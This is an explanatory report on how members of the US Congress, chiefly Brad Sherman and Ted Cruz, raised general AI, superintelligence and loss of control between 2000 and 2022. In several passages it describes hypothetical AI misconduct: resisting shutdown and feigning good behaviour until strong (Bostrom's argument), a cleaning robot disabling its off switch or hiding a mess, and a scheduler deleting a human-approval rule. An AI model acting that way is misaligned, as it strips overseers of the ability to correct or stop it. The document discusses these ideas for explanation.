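# General and superhuman AI in the US Congress before 2023: who raised it, and what followed

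## General AI, loss of control, and how members of Congress put remarks on the record

Between 2000 and 2022, a few members of the US Congress publicly asked whether machines might one day match human intelligence, surpass it, or escape human control. Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, first raised the subject at the start of the century and kept returning to it. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, raised it at a Senate hearing in 2016. A House hearing in 2018 dealt with artificial general intelligence, and late in 2022 Congress passed a law on dangers that could destroy civilization worldwide. All of this happened before OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made AI a daily topic in Washington.

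### The terms

Almost all the AI that Congress dealt with in those years was narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a few. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from the National Science and Technology Council, gives strategy games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition as examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, would match people across most intellectual tasks. A phone app that translates a menu cannot also work out whether the diner can afford the meal or write a letter of complaint. A general AI could do all of these, as an ordinary adult can.

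Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. The council's definition required behavior at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks", rather than on most tasks. A system that did the work of a good lawyer and a good accountant, but could not learn to run a kitchen, might meet a definition that covered only most tasks and still not meet the council's.

Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, would far exceed people in most intellectual tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not superintelligent because it could only play chess. A general AI would not necessarily be superintelligent either. It might be about as good at chemistry as a typical chemist, while a superintelligence would outperform a whole department of chemists, as well as physicists and historians. One proposed route from general AI to superintelligence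 is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design successively better ones and quickly surpass people. The council thought it far from certain that this was possible, and noted that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

Loss of control is a separate idea from general AI. It means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. A cleaning robot that knocks over a vase has malfunctioned, but its owner can still switch it off. Loss of control would begin if the robot had disabled the switch so that it could keep cleaning. General AI would not necessarily lead to this. The council wrote that many researchers expected intelligent systems to work as helpers and teammates of people. A program can also be hard to stop without having general intelligence, as computer worms show.

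In this report, a mention is a member's own words, or a text that members sponsored, about human-level AI, superhuman AI or loss of control. A witness's warning counts only if a member takes it up. Job loss, bias and autonomous weapons do not count on their own, because a member can discuss any of them with only narrow AI in mind. A senator's question about how many truckers will lose their work to self-driving trucks does not count, but a question about what people will do once machines can do every job does, because it concerns general AI. A remark about a weapon that picks its own targets counts only if the member also asks whether its commanders could still stop it. Skeptical remarks count too, such as a member's dismissal of superintelligence as science fiction.

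### The public warnings, 2014 to 2017

Members who discussed general AI after 2014 had a lively public debate to draw on. In spring 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a newspaper essay arguing that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. By October, the essay had prompted arguments about whether robots would enslave humanity, according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*.

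That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the fullest case in his book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a high level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so nobody should assume that a very capable machine would share human values. Most goals are also easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. A superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to do both. On this view, people have to work out how to control such a machine before they build it. The argument's weakness is that it assumes a lot about systems nobody had built, including how suddenly their abilities might grow.

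Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, reached a far larger audience with far less argument. On August 2, 2014, Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a message that Live Science's *Elon Musk* reprinted. On October 24, at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an audience member asked Musk about AI. Musk replied that it might be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, meaning a threat to human survival, according to Kedmey's (2014) *Time* article, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk then compared AI developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. According to Silicon Republic, Musk also leaned towards some regulatory oversight, the part of the answer most obviously addressed to lawmakers. But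 people remembered the demon comparison, which Cruz brought up at the 2016 hearing.

AI researchers took a milder position. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people eventually signed it, including Hawking, Musk and many leading AI researchers. They called for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial, but did not ask Congress for a law.

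In July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization and that regulators should act before a disaster happened. In August, when North Korea was testing long-range missiles, he tweeted that AI posed vastly more risk than that country did. Barbara Comstock, a Republican representative from Virginia, cited Musk's remarks at the 2018 House hearing.

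### The White House view in October 2016

The Obama administration gave its own assessment between Musk's two rounds of warnings. In 2016 the White House science office co-hosted five public workshops on AI and collected 161 written responses to a request for comment. On October 12 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published the resulting report.

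The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In the cover letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were very unlikely to show broad, human-level intelligence within 20 years. The council's main reason was that each application of narrow AI had seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could extend one solution into general intelligence, and decades of trying had made little progress. It also cited a history of overconfidence. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years.

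Other evidence in the same report made such a firm view harder to support. Experts' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In one survey of AI researchers, half of the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, then only 24 years away. The council also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead "rarely better than coin-flips", and another that found most of 95 predictions made since 1950 had put general AI about 20 years in the future. This record is a reason to doubt confident predictions that general AI is far off, as well as confident predictions that it is near.

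The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because in the near to medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should address existing security, privacy and safety risks, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. The argument had some merit. The council's examples of present-day safety problems came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might disable its cameras or cover the mess. Researchers who learn to prevent that are working on a small version of the problem that worried Bostrom.

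But the argument assumed that there was plenty of time, and that somebody would notice if there was not. The council did recommend that a federal subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI. Researchers at the workshops had suggested some, such as a robot that could do the full range of housecleaning as well as a person, or a program that could use what it learned from translating English into Spanish to write Russian poetry. The subcommittee was to report to senior administration officials and, where appropriate, consider telling the public. The recommendation did not mention Congress. The council also conceded that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

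The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the control of advanced AI, was nonetheless pleased. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quoted the line about long-term research and called the result "very promising". The advice was less useful to a member of Congress, because it amounted to research money and attention to existing risks, and Congress could provide both without talking about general AI.

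### Where a member can raise a subject

The simplest place for members to put remarks on the record is the House floor. *Nonlegislative Debate in the House* (Hudiburg, 2025) describes three kinds of speech that members give when no bill is pending: one-minute speeches, morning-hour speeches of up to five minutes, and special-order speeches of up to an hour. Members reserve the two longer kinds through their party leaders but choose the topic themselves, which makes the speeches particularly useful to junior members and the minority party. Nobody has to reply, and often few other members are present. In 1984 Speaker Tip O'Neill, annoyed by late-night attacks on the leadership, had the television cameras pan across the nearly empty chamber. Members can also insert written remarks in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of proceedings, so a speech printed there was not necessarily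 heard by anyone.

Hearings offer a better chance of an answer. Committees do most of Congress's detailed work, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides which bills and issues a committee takes up, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. A chair can hold a hearing on a topic even when there is no bill on it. Other members mostly have to fit their concerns into the chair's subject, and some House committees require questions to be relevant to it.

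A hearing usually begins with opening statements. In the House, the chair must use one to announce the subject, and each committee decides who else may make one, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains. The House Science Committee's 2006 rules limited all members' opening statements to ten minutes in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. An opening statement lets a member frame a subject in prepared words, but witnesses can ignore it.

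A question is harder to ignore. House rules give each member five minutes to question each witness, as they did in 2006, although committees may allow more. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule, but some of its committees set a five-minute limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Five minutes is enough to get an expert's view of superintelligence on the record, but rarely enough to test it. Because committee staff often draft the questions, a question about general AI is good evidence that the member or a staffer thought it worth asking, but weaker evidence of what the member believed.

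A member who runs out of time can send a question for the record, a written question that the witness answers after the hearing. These questions allow more detail, and Research!America's *QFR Backgrounder* (2026), an explainer from a group that lobbies for medical research, lists spending decisions and later legislation among the things the answers can shape. They attract little notice because the exchange happens in writing, after the audience has left. According to the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Hearing Transcripts* page, its published transcripts include both the questions and the answers. House committees can choose whether to include them and don't have to print a transcript at all, so a question missing from the published record may still have been asked.

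A member who wants to oblige anyone to act needs legislative text, because a hearing can't do that. Any member can introduce a bill, and a bill can define general AI, order a study or create an office, but introducing it guarantees only a number and a referral to committee. Most bills go no further. The next step is a markup, where committee members propose amendments and vote. According to *House Committee Markups*, a primer on the procedure, this is their most substantial opportunity to change a bill before it reaches the full House. A member could use it to add a sentence on loss of control to another member's bill, or to remove one. But the chair normally chooses the text to be marked up, and committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to approve the result.

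When a House committee sends a bill to the floor, it usually also issues a written report on what the bill does and why the House should pass it. Members can add their own views, so a concern that the committee rejected in markup can still be published. These reports are not law, but those that accompany the yearly spending bills carry unusual weight. McNellis (2021) notes in *Appropriations Report Language* that they affect how agencies commit their money. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Bills* explains that this is because agencies have to justify their budgets to the same committees every year. A request for a study of general AI in one of these reports could therefore influence an agency even though it is not law, while a bill on the same subject would bind nobody until it had passed both chambers in identical form and survived any presidential veto. A bill that does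 not become law within the two-year Congress in which it was introduced dies and has to be reintroduced.

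## Brad Sherman's warnings about intelligence beyond the human, 2000 to 2022

Brad Sherman raised the prospect of intelligence beyond the human by questioning witnesses, offering amendments in committee, printing his own views in a committee report and speaking on the House floor. In *Issues of the Day* (2023), a floor speech, he dated his first remarks on the subject to 2000. By the end of 2003, he had raised it with a panel of experts, and federal law included a version of his concern, thirteen years before Cruz questioned witnesses in the Senate.

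Sherman worried about what he called "engineered intelligence", meaning any intelligence beyond the human level, whether computer engineers or genetic engineers produced it.

### The argument

Sherman (2007) made the case most fully in *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech to a health technology conference that he updated in October 2013. He called engineered intelligence a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected a computer to exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, and thought intelligent computers would be useful for building more intelligent ones, which is the idea of an intelligence explosion.

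Some people told Sherman not to worry, because even a malevolent computer would be stuck in a box, unable to affect the world. He replied that somebody would help it, since some people would lend the devil a pair of hands "in return for a good stock tip". A machine that could pick winning shares, for instance, could pay people to do things for it.

Sherman distinguished intelligence from "ambition", by which he meant a survival instinct and a desire to change one's surroundings in order to survive, usually with a desire to multiply. His washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. Since a mouse is not very intelligent, he reasoned that something other than intelligence must make it resist. He took comfort from the thought that a computer might therefore be far cleverer than any person and still not mind being unplugged. He also urged the Defense Advanced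 Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, to develop computers that were as useful as possible but had no self-awareness, or at least no ambition.

Genetic engineering worried Sherman more. He reasoned that microbes that did not try to survive or reproduce left no descendants, so anything engineers made from DNA would have ambition built in. He imagined a 2,000-pound mammal with a 300-pound brain, made from human DNA, that would outscore his listeners' grandchildren on the law school admission test. He also said engineers might start with a dog and produce an animal that was somewhat less intelligent than a person and had no civil rights.

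Sherman had once thought that the two professions were in a race, and that humanity's last decision would be whether its successors were carbon-based or silicon-based. By the time of the speech he considered a mixture more likely. He expected drugs, genetic changes and computer implants first to cure disease and then to improve healthy people, until the results were no longer quite human. He saw a bad precedent in either case, because the last more intelligent species to appear was our own ancestors, about 50,000 years ago, and the meeting "did not work out so well for the Neanderthals".

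Sherman compared the timing of engineered intelligence with that of nuclear weapons. On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a nuclear weapon was possible, and six years later the United States had used one. Sherman argued that engineered intelligence would arrive more slowly and that its benefits would come long before its dangers. Society would therefore have far more than six years to think, unless it wasted that time. He was confident that people who planned ahead could have supercomputers and better medicine without creating new levels of intelligence, and could then pause and decide whether to go further.

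The distinction between intelligence and ambition is the best part of this argument. Sherman was already drawing it in 2003, eleven years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), he wondered whether computer engineers could ever make a self-aware and ambitious machine, and noted that genetic engineers start with material that is already both. His answer to the box objection also holds up, because it does not require the machine to have any physical abilities of its own.

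But he took too much comfort from the distinction. A washing machine can't foresee that its owner will turn it off, so it is poor evidence about a machine that could. On Bostrom's later argument, a cleaning robot could disable its off switch without any survival instinct or wish to multiply, simply because it had worked out that it couldn't clean without power. This makes Sherman's advice to DARPA harder to follow than it sounds, because a computer that pursued no goals would not be very useful.

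The Neanderthal comparison is weaker still. Neanderthals and modern humans were both evolved animals that needed food and territory, so both had ambition in Sherman's sense. By his own reasoning, a computer might have no ambition, in which case the comparison fits the 2,000-pound mammal much better than AI. The comparison also works only if intelligence decided which of the two human groups survived.

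Sherman also told his audience that the change would be "gradual, not explosive", but if computers help to build better computers in a loop, the last stages could go very fast. He may have meant only the early stages, which would bring plenty of benefits and few visible dangers, giving a legislature little reason to act.

Sherman's case for acting anyway depended heavily on the figure of 25 years, which he attributed to experts who had testified before the House Science Committee.

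### What the experts said on April 9, 2003

The hearing was about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, and a bill to fund research on it. Concerns about nanotechnology overlapped with concerns about superhuman machines. The briefing paper for members, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), described an April 2000 *Wired* article by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together could make humans an endangered species. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican from New York, opened the hearing by rejecting the most extravagant fear, that tiny robots would turn the world into "gray goo".

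Sherman told the witnesses he had hours of things he wanted to discuss, but he had only five minutes. He spent nearly all of it on his own argument, including the Einstein letter and the Neanderthals. He said intelligence was the most explosive thing in the universe because it had produced nuclear fusion. American troops were then fighting in Iraq over its suspected weapons programs. Sherman described the war as a technology control project and suggested that anyone who thought it foolish to guide science should talk to the troops.

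Sherman was out of time when he asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence that surpassed any known human one. He told them to "shout out a number" and to choose one far enough away that nobody would hold them to it, saying the committee would forget it in less than a decade.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and software entrepreneur who wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, said 26 years. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said 45 years. Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, said "Actually, I hope never". He asked why public money should go towards a race of post-humans. Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that educates people about nanotechnology, said 25 to 30 years and was surprised that anyone had asked.

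Sherman told the committee in 2005 that the consensus among these answers had been 25 years. In the 2007 speech, he cited the hearing as showing a consensus that a computer would exceed human intelligence and pass the Turing test in roughly 25 years. A computer passes the test if a person exchanging text messages with it can't tell it from a human.

The discussion at the hearing does not support this. Two of the four witnesses gave numbers close to 25, one gave a number almost twice as high, and one gave none. Nobody mentioned the Turing test, and Sherman's question covered genetic engineering at the nanotechnology level as well as computers. The numbers are also a weak forecast, because only Kurzweil had a background in AI and the witnesses were answering on request, with a promise that nobody would remember what they said.

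Sherman put the claim most carefully in a 2005 committee report, saying that no expert had called 25 years unrealistically short. None had said so explicitly, but Colvin came close later in the hearing, describing superhuman intelligence as one of the "very, very far out things" that nobody could study with much accuracy.

The witnesses also disagreed about what would happen. Kurzweil pointed out that people with Parkinson's disease or hearing loss already had computers in their brains. He expected technology to enhance the human species rather than replace it, and Colvin agreed. Winner replied that most of the six billion people on the planet had no part in these plans and might want a say.

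Members mostly treated the exchange as a diversion. Boehlert responded by repeating Sherman's offer to buy the witnesses lunch. David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, joked that he had recognized a superior intelligence when he ran into Sherman on Pennsylvania Avenue. Wu then questioned Kurzweil closely about self-replicating machines, which need not be intelligent. He also defended the idea that lawmakers should help set limits on science, as they had on nuclear tests, while avoiding what the church did to Galileo.

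Chris Bell, a Democrat from Texas, asked the most direct follow-up. He said Winner's talk of a successor species would scare a lot of people, and asked whether nanotechnology researchers were really aiming for this. His question was more about public confidence than about AI. Nobody on the committee asked why Colvin's estimate was so much later than Kurzweil's, although the answer would have shown what the estimates were based on.

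### The clause in the 2003 nanotechnology law

The committee was considering a bill that Boehlert had introduced in February 2003 with Mike Honda, a Democrat from California. The bill already called for research on societal and ethical concerns, but it did not mention human or artificial intelligence. The committee marked it up a few weeks after the hearing.

Sherman and Bell wanted to reserve 5 percent of the research money for studies of its societal and ethical implications, the same share as in the Human Genome Project. At the hearing, Kurzweil had recommended 3 to 5 percent, and Colvin had also supported a fixed share. The Hill reported that the committee voted the proposal down. Sherman called the vote shortsighted. In an interview, he had asked whether people would recognize a 900-pound entity with two 50-pound brains as one of them, and whether they would play soccer with it.

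He had more success with a smaller request. Members accepted a Sherman amendment clarifying that the research should cover environmental implications and the implications of "possible development of non-human intelligence", according to a committee statement carried by SpaceNews.

The bill became the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act later that year. The act required the national program to address ethical, legal, environmental and other concerns, including the possibility that people would use nanotechnology to make humans more intelligent or to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

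Sherman was almost certainly responsible for this provision. The original bill had nothing like it, the committee credited him with the nearest equivalent, and it pairs enhanced humans with superhuman machines, as he did in nearly every speech. The exact words may not be his, since the committee's statement referred to non-human intelligence and the Act does not. The Act's wording suits his purposes better, because "non-human intelligence" could include a dolphin's, which does not exceed human capacity.

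So Congress had put superhuman AI into a statute, and no member appears to have fought over it. The law requires the program only to ensure that such concerns "are considered", according to the federal code as reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7501*. With the 5 percent gone, no fixed share of the budget was reserved for that requirement. Agencies could concentrate on the health and environmental effects of tiny particles, which Colvin had told the committee should be funded first.

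Section 5 of the Act required the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to evaluate the program as a whole every three years, according to the council's *Statement of Task*. The evaluation was to cover the program's technical accomplishments and whether it had achieved its goals.

### The supercomputing amendment, 2004 and 2005

Sherman's next opportunity was a bill on supercomputers. Judy Biggert, a Republican from Illinois, and Lincoln Davis, a Democrat from Tennessee, wanted federal agencies to give American researchers access to the fastest machines and to plan their computing programs together. The markup took place on June 16, 2004 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2004).

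Sherman first drafted an amendment that would have banned any computer science research that could lead to human-level machine cognition. He dropped it before the markup and instead proposed a study of the moral and legal implications of research that might produce cognition "equal or greater than human cognition", according to *House Science Committee Approves Two Computing Measures* (2004), by the Computing Research Association, which represents the field. He told the committee that machines smarter than humans might be as little as 25 years away, and that they might turn out like Data, the earnest android in *Star Trek*, or like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

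Boehlert objected that the amendment was so broad that it would halt computer science. He asked whether it would cover a computer that could beat a man at chess. The question was reasonable, since Deep Blue had already done that and was plainly not what Sherman meant. Sherman conceded that the text needed work. Boehlert persuaded him to withdraw the amendment, since it was going to fail anyway and a recorded vote would have meant calling back members who had left.

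In return, Boehlert promised to work with him on the issue. They agreed on language directing the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research, to support research on the implications of computers "capable of mimicking human abilities to learn, reason, and make decisions". Within a few months, Sherman's proposal had shrunk from a ban to a study to a line in an agency's research program, and it no longer mentioned machines that surpass people. The House passed the bill with this language, but the Senate never took it up, and it died at the end of the Congress.

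Biggert and Davis reintroduced the bill in 2005 without Sherman's language. Sherman offered the same compromise as an amendment on March 17, and this time Boehlert opposed it. The committee's report on the bill includes the full debate (U.S. House of Representatives, 2005), so the reasons are unusually clear.

Boehlert admitted that he was changing his position. The year before, he had kept his side of the agreement by trying to add the language to another of Biggert's bills, but found that Biggert, the computer industry and the Bush administration were all "adamantly opposed". The language had also become an obstacle in dealing with the Senate. He said he might have persisted if the problem were pressing, but that all the experts agreed it was not. In a press release reprinted in CRA's *House Science Passes HPC Authorization* (2005), the committee called what Sherman feared a "dystopia".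 Boehlert preferred to spend the money on underfunded science projects.

Biggert cited experts of her own. At a hearing on supercomputing in May 2004, Sherman had asked how close anyone was to a machine intelligent enough to be entitled to the minimum wage. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, replied "Not very", because the connections in a human brain far exceeded anything engineers could build or foresee. Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, put the most intelligent device of the day "roughly between a worm and an insect". He was more concerned about large computers being used to collect information. Biggert concluded that Sherman had a solution in search of a problem, and that agencies should study effects on privacy and the workplace instead.

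Both sides overstated their evidence. Sherman again presented the 2003 answers as a consensus. Boehlert's "all of the experts" left out Kurzweil and Peterson, who had given much shorter estimates at a hearing Boehlert chaired. Stevens's comparison to an insect described the machines of 2004 and did not show what would be possible in 2030. Marburger's answer was better evidence against Sherman, since it at least concerned the foreseeable future. It would have been more useful to debate how fast computers were improving, but nobody did.

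Sherman also cited DARPA, telling the committee that the agency's website announced a plan for a computer that would learn from experience, be aware of itself and reflect on its own behavior. The DARPA strategy that he attached to the report was more modest. It described computers of the time as "fundamentally unintelligent" and promised systems that "know what they're doing", such as a digital assistant that would learn a commander's preferences and prepare materials in advance. Biggert also pointed out that DARPA was outside the committee's jurisdiction. Sherman still had a point, because DARPA was paying for machines that could reason about their own goals and abilities, and the amendment would have paid somebody to think about the consequences.

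Doing so probably had little downside. Bart Gordon, the committee's senior Democrat, said the NSF had reviewed the language and found it consistent with research it already supported on the social effects of information technology. Boehlert was less warm, saying the agency could "probably live with it", but neither of them suggested that the NSF had objected.

Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican from California, said his friend Sherman would worry less about such machines if Arnold Schwarzenegger, then the state's Republican governor and the star of *The Terminator*, were a Democrat. Sherman replied that HAL was a Republican and Data a Democrat. Rohrabacher also said that the money would do more good if it made the country competitive, and called Sherman "a very expansive thinker". Sherman ended more seriously, asking whether members of the Transportation Committee would fund a bridge that was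 going to collapse in 26 years.

The amendment failed 17 to 19. Every Democrat who voted supported it, including Davis, the bill's lead cosponsor, and every Republican who voted opposed it. Sherman called the party-line split inexplicable, although Boehlert had already explained that the administration and a Republican subcommittee chair opposed the amendment. Nothing in the debate suggests that the parties were divided by their beliefs about superhuman machines. Gordon, the only other Democrat to speak on the amendment, discussed only the NSF's opinion.

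Sherman then added his own views to the committee's report. Under the heading "Should we at least study the implications of computers exceeding human intelligence", he wrote that the country should not rush into creating "a second cognitive intelligence on this planet" without studying what it would mean. The report contains no written reply from a colleague.

### Mockery, and a chairman's gavel

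That June, Sherman raised the subject in a commencement address at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He told the graduates that computer engineers were roughly three decades from creating a self-aware computer with intelligence far beyond human capacity (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026).

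Sherman raised it again in the Science Committee, probably on June 7, 2006, when members approved a package of science education and research bills that AIP's *House Science Committee Passes Education, Research Bills* (2006) described. He offered no amendment this time, but asked for further discussion and perhaps a report. He hoped that some of the researchers the bills would support might work on keeping very intelligent computers free of self-awareness and ambition.

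The trade publication *Inside Higher Ed* reported the request, and the Washington gossip site Wonkette picked it up. Its post *Brad Sherman* called the Science Committee the goofiest in Congress and credited the congressman with protecting families from "the Robot Menace". It suggested that if he wanted robots without self-awareness, ambition or intelligence, he should get them elected to Congress. The joke slightly changed Sherman's request, since he had not asked anyone to prevent intelligence. His distinction between intelligence and ambition was the most carefully thought-out part of his argument.

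After the Democrats won the House in 2006, Sherman chaired the subcommittee that dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons, so he could choose subjects for hearings. According to his office, Sherman said he held hearings in 2008 on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, could be a model for controlling AI and genetic engineering. The treaty was a natural model for him because he had compared the dangers of these technologies to those of nuclear weapons for years. It is an awkward fit for AI, because inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software, which anyone can copy.

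### After ChatGPT

On April 28, 2023, Sherman asked the House to devote 10 percent of all spending on AI research to preventing and monitoring for self-awareness, volition and ambition in AI, although he now expected the danger in the second half of the century. The only colleague who spoke during his half hour, Jodey Arrington of Texas, talked about Texas Tech University's hundredth birthday. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, describes a bill that would fund such research and create a monitoring program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2026, Sherman described the bill as recently introduced. That month he also proposed a nonbinding statement in favor of similar research, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026).

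## Ted Cruz's questions at the November 2016 Senate hearing

On November 30, 2016, Ted Cruz chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness. In 2003, Sherman had asked four witnesses how many years it would take to produce an intelligence beyond any known human one. Cruz put a similar question to the panel as a joke about a film. Seven weeks before the hearing, the White House had advised that fears about superintelligence should have little impact on policy.

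Most of the hearing was about research funding, the shortage of AI experts and competition with China. The witnesses also described uses of AI in hospitals, cars and spacecraft.

Cruz called the November 2016 hearing Congress's first on AI. Sherman's exchanges took place at hearings on nanotechnology and supercomputers, so they do not contradict his claim.

Four experts testified. Eric Horvitz ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, and Andrew Moore was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Greg Brockman was a cofounder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Steve Chien worked on AI for spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Press accounts of the exchange about general AI quote the first three but not Chien.

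### The exchange

Cruz's opening statement, which appears in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention general AI or loss of control. He said many people thought no technology would shape the next 50 years more than AI, but his examples were all narrow, such as Deep Blue, virtual assistants and self-driving vehicles. He said AI raised opportunities and potential threats, and the concerns he named were privacy and the possibility that China or Russia would take the lead.

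Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, quoted Cruz asking the witnesses "How concerned should we be about the general prospects of AI". He then rephrased the question with a reference to *The Terminator*, asking "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?"

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet is a self-aware military computer network that sees humanity as a threat and sends cyborgs back in time to kill resistance fighters. In the second film, Arnold Schwarzenegger's character says that Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and that "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense" (Fortune, 2026). That date was 19 years before Cruz's questions at the hearing.

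Cruz also asked the whole panel whether Elon Musk was right to worry that AI researchers might be "summoning the demon", according to CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016). The panel included Brockman, whose written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, named Musk as one of OpenAI's two chairmen.

The quotations from the exchange come from reporters' accounts. The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017), has the exact wording and any written questions that followed.

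Horvitz answered that there was a lot of hyperbole about AI, especially in Hollywood, and that nothing like Skynet was close to possible with current technology. But he said people should start answering basic questions now, such as how to stop systems from updating themselves or changing their own programming, Route Fifty reported.

That was the closest anyone came to discussing loss of control. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program must get a nurse's approval before moving a patient. If the program can rewrite its own code and calculates that waiting for approval slows it down, it might delete the rule, and the hospital would lose a safeguard that no one had decided to remove.

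Moore compared the AI systems of the day to "idiot savants", which were "only able to search the space we prescribe really well", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). A chess program, for instance, searches through legal moves and never considers distracting its opponent. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but a system limited in this way can still go wrong if its designers prescribe the space carelessly, as when a cleaning robot covers up a mess instead of removing it.

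Brockman said general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away". He thought it was more important to answer the questions people could answer now, because this would also help with longer-term ones. The Register gave job loss as an example of a longer-term question.

Brockman's range of ten to a hundred years was too wide to be much of a forecast. It included every guess Sherman got in 2003, which ran from 2028 to 2048. But the low end deserved attention. The White House had just called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years, while Brockman, who worked at a laboratory trying to build advanced AI, would not rule out general AI within ten years, by November 2026. The obvious follow-up was to ask what would have to happen for it to take ten years rather than a hundred. Route Fifty, The Register and CRA do not report that any senator asked this.

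### The joke and the coverage

Cruz's first version of the question, about the general prospects of AI, was better than his second because it invited the witnesses to look ahead. The second mentioned Skynet, which tied the subject to a self-aware, hostile machine in charge of weapons. An expert could truthfully dismiss such a machine without addressing Bostrom's argument, which requires neither self-awareness nor hostility. Horvitz's first response dismissed it in this way, and concerned only the technology of the day.

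The question about Musk at least referred to a real person's opinion, but Cruz picked the most colorful part of it. A senator could have made more use of Musk's support for oversight, which comes just before the demon remark in The Daily Dot's transcript.

Sherman had raised the subject in earnest, and Wonkette had made fun of him for it. By joking, Cruz could ask about Skynet without seeming to believe in it, and the witnesses still gave him serious answers. He also seems to have been curious, since he asked Musk about Skynet on a podcast in 2025, according to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him*.

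Cruz had reason to expect mockery. The day before the hearing, Gizmodo Australia introduced him as a senator "long believed to be a human man" and joked about rumors that he was building an amusement park full of robots and wanted a farm where he could kill androids. The jokes were about Cruz rather than general AI, but they would have made it harder for him to ask a serious question about machines taking over.

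The same article, ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*, reported that Horvitz believed machine intelligence would reach human-level consciousness. It also quoted an earlier video, made when he won a prize for his research, in which he acknowledged concerns that "we lose control of certain kinds of intelligences" but said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to be "very proactive", so his optimism depended partly on people doing the necessary work. Cruz could have asked him who was doing that work and whether they had enough money.

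Reporters covering the hearing mostly wrote about topics other than general AI. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) focused on the point in its title. It described the bipartisan support as the hearing's only pleasant surprise, because senators of both parties, including Cruz, had taken the witnesses seriously. The Register covered general AI in a few sentences before turning to who should pay when an intelligent machine makes a mistake. Route Fifty put the Skynet question at the end, after the shortage of skilled workers.

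Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* (2016) had the most alarming headline, about Congress discussing what people would do "in a World Run by Robots". The article itself covered research, industry and jobs, and did not mention Skynet or loss of control, although Cruz had asked about both in some form. CRA's account of the exchange was only a paragraph long, but it was the most useful because it recorded what the witnesses thought should happen next.

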